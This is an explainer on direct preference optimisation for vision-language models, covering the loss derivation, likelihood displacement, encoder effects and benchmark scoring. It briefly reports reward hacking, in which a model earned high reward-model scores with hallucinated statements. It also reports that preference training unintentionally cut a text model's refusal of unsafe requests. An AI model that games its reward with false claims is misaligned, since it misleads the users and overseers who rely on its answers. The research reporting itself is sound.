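# Direct preference optimisation of multimodal models: which abilities improve and which get worse

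## Vision-language models and training on preferences

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 for text-only models. By the end of that year, researchers had applied it to vision-language models, mostly to stop them from describing things that were not in the picture. The training also affects other abilities, such as reading text in a photograph or reasoning about a chart, improving some and worsening others.

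### Parts and training stages

Most vision-language models have an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, the connector converts these into the format the language model uses, and the language model produces the answer. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, is typical. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its encoder cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide and computes features for each one. The connector, a two-layer neural network, joins the features of every four neighbouring patches and projects them to the size of the language model's word vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the resulting vectors then sit in the language model's context like the embedding of any other token (a word or a piece of one). A photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels therefore becomes 1,200 tokens, placed before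 the question.

The parts differ greatly in size. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory with the same three-part design. In the 8B version, the encoder has 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the language model has 8.2 billion. Most of what training can change is therefore in the language model, which starts out as a finished text model and has already learned which things usually go together.

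A few recent models do without a separate encoder. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12B version of Google DeepMind's model that replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single 35-million-parameter projection of raw image patches. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) convert each training image in advance into codes from a fixed vocabulary of 131,072, so no encoder runs alongside their language model. In all these designs, the image is still part of the prompt, and DPO adjusts the probability of the text answer.

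Training usually has three stages: pretraining, instruction tuning and alignment with human preference (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, 2025). Pretraining connects images to language. For Qwen2.5-VL, it began with 1.5 trillion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition, which trained only the encoder, and continued with another 2.6 trillion tokens that trained the encoder and the language model together. Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given questions. The Qwen team used about two million examples for this stage, half of them without images. The preference stage is small by comparison, and Yu and colleagues' survey found in early 2025 that most multimodal models still skipped it.

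### Preference pairs and what to do with them

A preference pair consists of an image, a question and two answers, with the better answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a photograph shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and the question asks for the rider's gender. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, answered that the rider was a woman. In a preference pair, this would be the rejected answer, and the chosen answer would be the correct one, that no one is riding the motorcycle.

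Whether an answer is marked as chosen or rejected depends on the answer it is paired with. After preference training, a version of the same model replied that the image showed just a parked motorcycle and did not give enough information to determine the rider's gender, then advised against making assumptions. This answer is better than inventing a woman but worse than the plain correction, so it could be the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another. Sun and colleagues asked their annotators to look first for the answer with fewer hallucinations, meaning statements that the image does not support, and to compare helpfulness only if the two answers tied.

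Supervised fine-tuning would use only the correct answer from this example. It raises the probability of each word in that answer but does not mark the invented woman as a mistake. If the training set contains an invented detail, the model learns to reproduce that too.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses both answers, but it takes more steps. First, developers train a separate reward model on many such pairs until it gives the better answer in each pair a higher score. Then the vision-language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the vision-language model to favour answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much. This process requires a lot of memory. By training only a small set of added parameters, Sun and colleagues fitted the four models they needed into the memory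 of one graphics processor: the model in training, the reward model, a value model that the algorithm uses for its estimates, and a copy of the original model.

DPO needs neither a reward model nor new answers generated during training. It uses existing pairs of answers and raises the model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that skipping the generation step saves work. However, the pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so after some training they may no longer resemble anything the model would write. Wang and colleagues class DPO as offline reinforcement learning because the pairs are fixed. In their view, offline methods train more efficiently but generally reach lower peak performance than online methods, which keep learning from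 the model's own new answers. They argue that both have an advantage over supervised fine-tuning because they also use bad answers, which lets training remove poor regions from the model's range of outputs.

### Why researchers turned to preferences for images

The vision-language models of 2023 were fine-tuned on little data, and some of it was wrong. LLaVA's fine-tuning set contained 150,000 conversations about images, while Flan, a collection for text models, had more than 100 million examples. GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA conversations from captions and the positions of labelled objects, without seeing the images. Some conversations therefore contradicted their images, and Sun and colleagues found that automatic filters could not easily remove these conversations. Fine-tuning on them teaches a model to make confident claims that the image does not support.

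Sun and colleagues published what they believed to be the first successful use of RLHF on this problem in September 2023. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons, which they considered cheap. Their reward model had started from the same fine-tuned model whose errors it was supposed to catch. It sometimes missed hallucinations, so the model in training could earn high scores with false statements. Developers of text models had dealt with this failure, known as reward hacking, by collecting fresh human judgements as the model changed. Sun and colleagues judged repeated collection too costly and instead gave the reward model extra facts about each image, such as human-written captions. They reported a 60% improvement over other models on MMHal-Bench, a 96-question test they had built to measure hallucination.

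DPO simplified training but still required judgments about which answer was better. Yu and colleagues describe several early ways of obtaining them. RLHF-V used only 1,400 answers corrected by people and gave the corrected passages extra weight in the loss. Wrong objects made up 41% of these cases, wrong positions 20% and wrong numbers 17%. For HA-DPO, GPT-4 checked the model's own image descriptions for hallucinations, and the researchers then rewrote the better and worse versions to match in style. Silkie used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to rate 12 models' answers to a broad range of instructions, and looked for gains well beyond reducing hallucination.

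Such wider effects were visible from the start. Sun and colleagues used RLHF to reduce false statements, but on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers against those of a text-only GPT-4, their smaller model improved most on complex questions. It gained 14.5 points there, compared with 4.4 on detailed description and 4.2 on conversation. Longer answers may explain part of that gain. Sun and colleagues observed that RLHF made answers longer, that automatic judges may favour long answers, and that longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. They added a length penalty to limit the increase in length.

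Newer studies of DPO report both benefits and problems. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on benchmarks for multimodal models, with large gains on tasks that depend on vision. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested a model on images paired with text that contradicted them. Before DPO, the model mostly followed whichever came last. Training on 1,834 preference pairs made it follow misleading images less often overall, but it still favoured whichever came last. With the image last, its lean towards the image hardly changed, from 68 to 66 on a scale where 0 is balance. With the text last, its lean towards the text grew from 69 to 88, so the model became harder to mislead with images partly because it gave them less weight.

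People adopted direct preference optimisation to reduce false statements, but it also changes how much a model relies on the image, and probably what it can do with the image. The question for research since Silkie is which abilities improve, which get worse, and how far that depends on the preference pairs.

### DPO in open models of 2025 and 2026

Several open releases since early 2025 include a DPO stage, so the neglect that Yu and colleagues complained of did not last. These releases use DPO at different points in training and often combine it with other methods.

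Qwen2.5-VL, from February 2025, has the simplest arrangement: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then release. The DPO data consisted of pairs with images and pairs with text alone, and the model trained on each pair once. The encoder stayed frozen, so DPO could not change the features that the encoder extracts from an image. Any improvement in perception must come from better use of existing features.

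By August 2025, some releases used DPO to prepare the model for online reinforcement learning. The *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025), from another Alibaba team, describes this order. The team generated groups of candidate answers with their own model. To form pairs, they checked reasoning answers against known solutions and had a multimodal model score the rest. They then trained all parts of the model, including vision, and added a second loss to keep training stable. This loss directly rewards likely answers, as in supervised fine-tuning. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, freezing the vision parts to avoid damaging the model's general abilities.

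InternVL3.5 follows a similar order with mixed preference optimisation, which combines the DPO loss with two other losses. Wang and colleagues give two practical reasons for putting this stage first. Several models can share one set of generated answers, so the answers don't have to be generated separately for each model. Models that had gone through this stage also reached a higher score with fewer steps of online reinforcement learning. Nvidia used a similar order for *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model for text, images, video and audio. It was trained first with a DPO loss and a second loss on whether each answer is correct, then with four rounds of reinforcement learning.

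Other developers apply DPO after reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI, does so because its reasoning models solved hard problems well but were poor at conversation. It uses an online form of DPO, in which the current model writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the DPO loss is applied to the pair. Avoiding a reward model was one of DPO's original attractions, but the online form needs one to rank new answers as the model changes. Liu and colleagues report that the online form matched human preferences significantly better than the offline one. It also reduced the problem of answers that never end, because any answer stuck in a loop automatically counted as the loser. The 14B and 8B reasoning models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The 3B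 model did not improve much on public tests, although it did better in the company's own human evaluations.

Apertus 1.5, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre CSCS released in October 2026, was also trained with DPO after reinforcement learning. The 70B model went through an offline round and then an online one, and the 8B model through an online round only. The average score on a suite of text benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model, which gained 25.9 points in chat. None of the preference pairs contained an image. The reward model for Ministral 3 is also text-based. A vision-language model can thus go through a full preference stage in which no person or model compares an answer with an image, so any change in its perception is a side effect.

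Not every vision-language model is trained with DPO. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, distillation from a stronger model and online reinforcement learning, but no DPO stage. The reinforcement learning rewards include human preference and performance on tasks where models are known to make perception errors, such as counting objects in counter-intuitive images and reading clocks.

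These training recipes make it hard to isolate the effect of DPO from the scores of finished models. The results of InternVL3.5 and Ovis2.5 reflect several training stages, and Qwen3-VL differs from its predecessor in much more than the lack of a DPO stage. Experiments that measure the same abilities in one model before and after DPO provide better evidence.

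## What the DPO loss does when the prompt contains an image

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the RLHF objective. The derivation was written for text prompts, but it also holds for prompts with images. It shows that the loss leaves some things uncontrolled, including how likely the chosen answer is after training.

### From a reward to a loss

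Let $m$ be the image, $q$ the question and $y$ an answer. The model being trained assigns the answer probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)$, and the reference model assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)$. Models generate one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(m,q,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

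Here $r$ is the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. With some algebra, the same expression becomes

$$\beta \log Z(m,q) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid m,q) = \frac{1}{Z(m,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\,e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}$$

The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1 and does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best model is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, the ratio of their probabilities is $e$ (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model.

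Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} + \beta \log Z(m,q)$$

They then used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring the chosen answer $y_w$ to the rejected answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

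$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both answers belong to the same image and question, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(m,q)$, and the subtraction removes it. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big), \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid m,q) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid m,q)\big] \quad (i = w, l)$$

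Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, already used this form, with every term conditioned on the image. The difference inside the square brackets is the answer's log-ratio. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the answer's implicit reward $\hat r$. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$. The formula does not compare an answer's probability with and without the image. If the wording alone is enough to identify the rejected answer, the loss can fall without the model using the image.

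### Beta and the gradient weight

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)\big]$$

The bracket pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with equal strength. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ weights the pair. It starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one, and shrinks towards 0 as the chosen answer's lead grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a model's output degenerate.

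The margin is $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios, so a margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 4 if $\beta$ is 0.5. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the model to move a long way from the reference model before the pair has little effect on training. Most developers use one value for all pairs, though the 2025 project MM-RLHF raises $\beta$ for pairs whose responses clearly differ in quality.

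According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's likelihood when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current model. If a pair always appears with the same label, the chosen answer wins 100% of the time in the data, but the implied chance, which is computed with $\sigma$, never quite reaches 1. More training therefore always widens the margin between the chosen and rejected answers a little further.

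### How the loss falls while the chosen answer becomes less likely

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training changes the log-probabilities of two answers as follows.

| Answer | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −43 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Rejected | −42 | −65 | −23 | −2.3 |

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or 0.693. Afterwards the margin is $-0.3 + 2.3 = 2$ and the loss is about 0.127. The loss has fallen even though the chosen answer is now $e^3$, or about 20, times less likely than before. This is because the rejected answer has become almost ten billion times less likely, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen to −37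 and the rejected answer's had fallen to −59.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can keep falling solely because the rejected answer becomes less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each halving of the rejected answer's probability adds 0.07 to the margin, even when the model already almost never gives that answer.

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It is common, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers also fell on a test set. The fall tends to persist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. An alternative loss that constrains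 a chosen answer more strongly as its probability drops cut this share to 4.21%.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so if both the chosen and rejected answers lose probability, other answers must gain it. That is harmless if the gain goes to a paraphrase of the chosen answer. But Razin and colleagues showed, by training text-only models on a single prompt with one-word answers, that it can also go to an answer with the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

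Their explanation starts from how a language model picks the next token. The model has a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$ and gives high probability to tokens whose vectors align with its current internal state. In this simple case, a DPO step favours tokens in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

"No" and "Never" both express negation, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and can point towards "Yes".

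For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states as it processes each answer. The score is $\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$, where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these states for the chosen and rejected answers. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the effect. Whether displacement occurs therefore depends on the pairs and on how the particular model represents them.

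The two answers in a pair meant to reduce hallucination often share much of their content. The preferred answer might describe a black motorcycle beside a wall, and the rejected one might add a rider who isn't in the photograph. If both answers open with the same words, those words contribute equally to both terms of the loss and cancel. After the first difference, the correct words they share appear in different contexts and no longer cancel. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer then lowers the probability of "motorcycle" and "wall" as well as "rider".

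In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed displacement in vision-language models, using the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3 and about 320,000 preference pairs. They argue that displacement takes probability away from words grounded in the image, so the model relies on what usually appears in text and hallucinates more. To prevent this, they multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which shrinks once the margin exceeds a target that grows with the length of the answers. In the example above, with a target of 1, the coefficient would be 0.57, so the loss would push the rejected answer down about half as strongly as it pushes the chosen one up.

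This change reversed the fall in the chosen answer's reward and generally gave better scores than standard DPO on tests of hallucination and general ability. These results fit the paper's account of hallucination, but the method also adjusts for answer length, so preventing displacement may not be the only reason for the better scores.

### Why abilities outside the pairs can suffer

In the RLHF objective, the KL penalty covers every answer that the model might give to the training prompts. DPO approximates this penalty with two fixed answers per prompt. No term in the loss measures whether a third answer has become far more likely, and nothing in it protects answers to prompts missing from the data. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, training that makes it less likely to name correct details in one kind of description may also make it worse at reading a sign or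 a chart, even if no pair asks for either.

Razin and colleagues clearly showed such damage in text-only models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. The share of unsafe requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from refusals to compliant answers, even though no pair marked compliance as better than refusal.

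*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* reports that vision-language models trained with DPO averaged 61.0 over 16 benchmarks with 20,000 preference pairs and 61.4 with 60,000, but only 54.7 with 150,000. Between 60,000 and 150,000 pairs, scores for reading text and charts fell most, from 64.0 to 50.1, even though the training data included questions about documents. Scores on knowledge questions fell by only about three points. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stayed the same throughout, and a smaller one might have prevented some of the decline. Supervised fine-tuning also gave worse results with too much data.

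### What the usual remedies protect

The most direct remedy adds a supervised loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)$$

In the worked example, the added term would rise from $40\lambda$ to $43\lambda$, so it would push the chosen answer's probability back up. InternVL3.5 and Ovis2.5 both include a loss of this kind, and mDPO, a variant designed for images, uses an anchor term to keep the chosen answer's reward from falling. The added loss protects only the chosen answers, so it doesn't protect other abilities unless those answers use them. Like any supervised fine-tuning, it also teaches the model any mistakes in those answers.

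Razin and colleagues found that adding a supervised loss prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, raised refusals further. The benefit of adding a supervised loss seems small for ordinary image questions. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* tested mixed preference optimisation, which adds a supervised loss and a loss on whether each answer is good. This method scored 61.5 on average, compared with 61.0 for plain DPO.

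The results can be uneven in medical models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, trained two models using DPO with and without the added loss. The chosen answers were reference answers, and the rejected answers were either hallucinated versions written by GPT-4o or the model's own answers to a noisy image. The table gives percentages for DPO alone, then for DPO with the added loss.

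| Model and source of rejected answers | Accuracy on image questions | Contradicted statements in captions (lower is better) | Completeness of radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, GPT-4o | 41.3 → 42.0 | 13.9 → 19.2 | 11.0 → 13.1 |
| LLaVA-Med, noisy image | 39.0 → 40.6 | 11.6 → 21.2 | 17.7 → 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, GPT-4o | 53.2 → 51.7 | 26.9 → 28.8 | 22.3 → 22.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, noisy image | 51.1 → 52.4 | 25.9 → 25.0 | 22.5 → 22.1 |

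Many of these differences are small, and the caption test has only 164 images. The large changes are in LLaVA-Med's captions, where the added loss term brought contradictions back to about the level of supervised fine-tuning alone, 20.4%. This is probably because the term makes DPO behave more like supervised fine-tuning, which can improve or worsen results.

A small learning rate protects more broadly, because it limits how far every parameter moves. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* found that DPO needed much smaller learning rates than supervised fine-tuning, partly because each DPO step processes two answers per example. Using each pair only once, as the Qwen team did for Qwen2.5-VL, also limits how far the parameters move. Over repeated passes, chosen answers steadily lose probability while the loss continues to improve, so stopping early is probably more useful than one would judge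 from the loss alone.

Training with low-rank adapters leaves the original weights unchanged and updates only small added matrices. This restricts the changes that training can make and lets developers recover the old model by removing the adapters. But while the adapters are in place, they affect how the model processes every prompt. The loss also stays the same, so displacement can still occur.

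Freezing the image encoder preserves the features it extracts, which is useful if the preference data covers only a narrow range of images. However, the language model may still stop using those features. Huang and colleagues froze both the encoder and the connector, and displacement still occurred, entirely through changes in the language model.

### Whether DPO changes the image encoder

If the image encoder is trainable, the gradient of the loss runs back through the language model and the connector into the encoder. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) measured the effect in models built from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 image encoders. The researchers gave the models the same instruction training, then trained all parameters on 20,000 examples with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning. Both methods used the same images, questions and chosen answers, but only DPO used the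 rejected answers.

The researchers then detached the encoder and connector from the language model and trained a simple classifier on the extracted features to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard image collection. With a 1.5B language model and a large encoder, accuracy was 50.5% after DPO and 48.5% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO had a smaller lead, 30.9% to 30.2%, on a similar test of identifying which object each patch of an image belonged to. Increasing the number of training examples from 3,000 to 40,000 improved ImageNet accuracy with DPO but not with supervised fine-tuning.

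Maps of the gradients suggest a reason. When a question concerned one part of the image, such as whether a window had curtains, the DPO gradient concentrated on that part, while the supervised gradient was more scattered. When the model was asked to describe the whole photograph, the two gradients looked alike. The researchers think that the contrast between a chosen and a rejected answer directs learning to the relevant visual details. The maps illustrate individual images, so they support this explanation but do not prove it.

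A better test of usefulness is to put the trained encoder into a new model. The researchers froze a SigLIP2 encoder, connected it to a fresh 1.5B language model and trained the rest. The average score was 52.4 with the original encoder, 54.6 with one that had gone through instruction training and supervised fine-tuning, and 55.6 when DPO replaced the supervised fine-tuning. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without DPO, and using DPO for the last 20,000 examples added one point.

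These experiments show that DPO can change an encoder and leave it with better features than supervised fine-tuning does. It is less clear whether DPO makes the encoder better than it was before DPO began. The data may also have favoured DPO, since it came from a collection made for preference training. With only examples whose chosen answers were under 30 words, DPO's average lead on image questions shrank from 1.7 points to 0.5 for models with a 3B language model. A form of online reinforcement learning produced a similar lead over supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet in another model, so the advantage is not unique to DPO.

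None of this applies to a model such as Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder stayed frozen during DPO.

### When the answers are images

Some models generate images as well as answering questions about them. DPO can also train these models by comparing two images made from the same text prompt, in which case the image is the answer instead of part of the prompt. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, tried both uses of DPO on Janus-Pro, an open model that generates each image as 576 tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384. They trained low-rank adapters in the language model, kept the image encoders frozen and set $\beta$ to 0.1.

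Training on 1,300 pairs of text answers reduced the 7B model's loss to 0.219. If every pair had the same loss, the gap between the two log-ratios would be about 14. The model also mentioned more correct details about images, with its score rising from 2.49 to 2.75 on a scale from 0 to 6. Rao and Rachuri attribute 42% of this gain to longer answers. The gain was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons, but not after.

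The loss ended at 0.691 after training on 288 pairs of images, in which a real photograph was the chosen answer and a generated image the rejected one. This is almost exactly $\ln 2$, the value for a model that has learned no preference. Generated images also matched their prompts no better after training, with the score going from 26.87 to 26.74, well within chance variation. Pairs of two generated images gave the same result. In the 1B model, training on image pairs lowered the score from 25.10 to 24.13.

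The same adapters learned from text pairs, so weak adapters do not explain the failure. Rao and Rachuri suspect the cause is how the model represents images. A picture's quality depends on how all 576 tokens fit together, while DPO adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, which may barely differ between a good and a bad image. Their gradient measurements fit this explanation. Gradients from image pairs were about 14 times larger than those from text pairs but had almost no consistent direction from one pair to the next, so successive steps may largely have cancelled out. However, they used only 288 pairs and one family of models, so larger datasets or models that represent images differently could give another result.

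When Rao and Rachuri trained on text pairs and image pairs together with equal weights, the large gradients eliminated the 7B model's gain in answering questions about images. When they gave the text pairs about 92% of the weight to offset the much greater length of the image answers, the gain was only 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance.

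## How the abilities are measured and how far the scores can be trusted

Most claims about what DPO does to a vision-language model rest on a few public benchmarks, some of them small. One of the most common benchmarks for hallucination has 96 questions, so a handful of answers can determine whether training seems to have helped.

### MME and its scoring rule

The best-known results for Silkie come from *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a test of perception and cognition. Perception has ten subtasks. Four cover coarse recognition (whether an object is present, how many there are, where it is and what colour), five cover fine-grained recognition (film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks), and one covers text reading. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, also count text reading as fine-grained perception. Cognition has four subtasks: commonsense reasoning, calculation,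 translation from Chinese to English, and code.

Each image comes with two questions. The correct answer to one is yes and to the other no, and both end with an instruction to answer yes or no. An answer that does not begin with either word counts as wrong. The score for a subtask is

$$100 \times \left(\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{questions}} + \frac{\text{images with both answers correct}}{\text{images}}\right)$$

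The maximum score is 200 per subtask, or 2,000 in total for perception and 800 for cognition. Random guessing scores about 75 per subtask, and answering yes every time scores 50.

Under this rule, a correct answer is worth three times as much if the model also gets the other question about the image right. Its value also depends on the size of the subtask.

| Subtasks | Questions in each | Points for one more correct answer |
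|---|---|---|
| Existence, count, position, colour | 60 | 1.7 or 5.0 |
| Posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks, artworks | 294 to 400 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Text reading | 40 | 2.5 or 7.5 |
| Commonsense | 140 | 0.7 or 2.1 |
| Calculation, translation, code | 40 | 2.5 or 7.5 |

### Tests that a language model grades

*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) asks models 218 questions about 200 images, which they answer in their own words. The questions combine six abilities: recognition, text reading, knowledge, spatial awareness, mathematics and writing. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer, without seeing the image, and gives a mark between 0 and 1. For example, a model that finds only one of an equation's two solutions gets 0.5. GPT-4's marks varied between runs even at the setting that should minimise randomness, so the researchers averaged five runs.

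Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench with 96 questions, 12 for each of eight types, such as counting, comparison and questions about absent objects. They picked questions that made an early LLaVA model hallucinate. A text-only GPT-4 rates the model's answer from 0 to 6, using a list of objects in the image and an answer written by a person. Answers without hallucinations get at least 3, and more informative answers get more. A second score, the hallucination rate, is the share of answers that contain a hallucination. In a check on two models, GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination.

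MathVista and MMMU test reasoning. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the expanded version of the Silkie study, describes MathVista as 6,141 examples involving charts, geometry, word problems, textbook questions and general questions about images. MMMU has 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. In MathVista, a language model only extracts the final answer from the response, and a program then checks it. MMMU is mostly multiple choice and needs no grading model. According to Li and colleagues, MMMU scores depend heavily on what the tested model's underlying language model already knows, so a change in score may have little to do with vision.

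### Tests that count objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a test that asks whether an image contains a given object, such as a chair. Half the questions are about absent objects. The test picks the absent objects at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, 2025). The full test has 27,000 questions, 9,000 from each of three image collections.

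Papers usually report POPE results as accuracy or F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds. A useless model can get a respectable F1. In results that Sun and colleagues reproduce, one version of LLaVA answered yes to 99% of questions and still had an F1 of 66.4.

CHAIR is a way of scoring descriptions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) defines two versions:

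$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

A program matches the words in the description to labelled objects in the image. Some later work, including *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), counts whole captions instead of sentences in the second formula. Long descriptions are then more likely to get a high score, because one mistake anywhere counts against the whole caption.

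*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests models' image descriptions and their answers to yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations, without using a grading model. It has 1,004 images and, according to *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), about 15,000 annotations. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) lists four measures for the descriptions: a CHAIR score, coverage, the share of descriptions with any hallucination, and how closely the hallucinated objects match those that people might imagine.

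### How many answers lie behind a gain

DPO raised the cognition score of Silkie's base model, Qwen-VL-Chat, from 362.5 to 397.1. A net change of 5 to 14 answers could produce this 34.6-point gain if it all came from the 40-question subtasks, compared with 17 to 49 answers if it all came from commonsense. The lower range is probably closer to the actual number, since Li and colleagues saw the clearest cognition gains in code and translation.

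The accuracies that Fu and colleagues published for Qwen-VL-Chat allow a rough estimate of how much its scores would typically vary if the test used other images of the same kind. Each image contributes 0, 50 or 200 points to a subtask's average, depending on whether the model gets neither, one or both of its questions right. In the code subtask, the model got neither right for 45% of the images, one for 45% and both for 10%. The average is therefore 42.5 and the standard deviation about 58. Dividing by the square root of 20, the number of images, gives a standard error of 13 points. The same calculation for all four cognition subtasks, with the results combined, gives a standard error of about 24 points for their total.

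If the two models' scores were independent, this much uncertainty in each would give the difference a standard error of about 35 points, as large as Silkie's gain. The comparison is more precise because both models answered the same questions. If their scores on individual images correlated at about 0.74 or more, the gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation that high is plausible for two versions of one model, but the published totals are not enough to check it.

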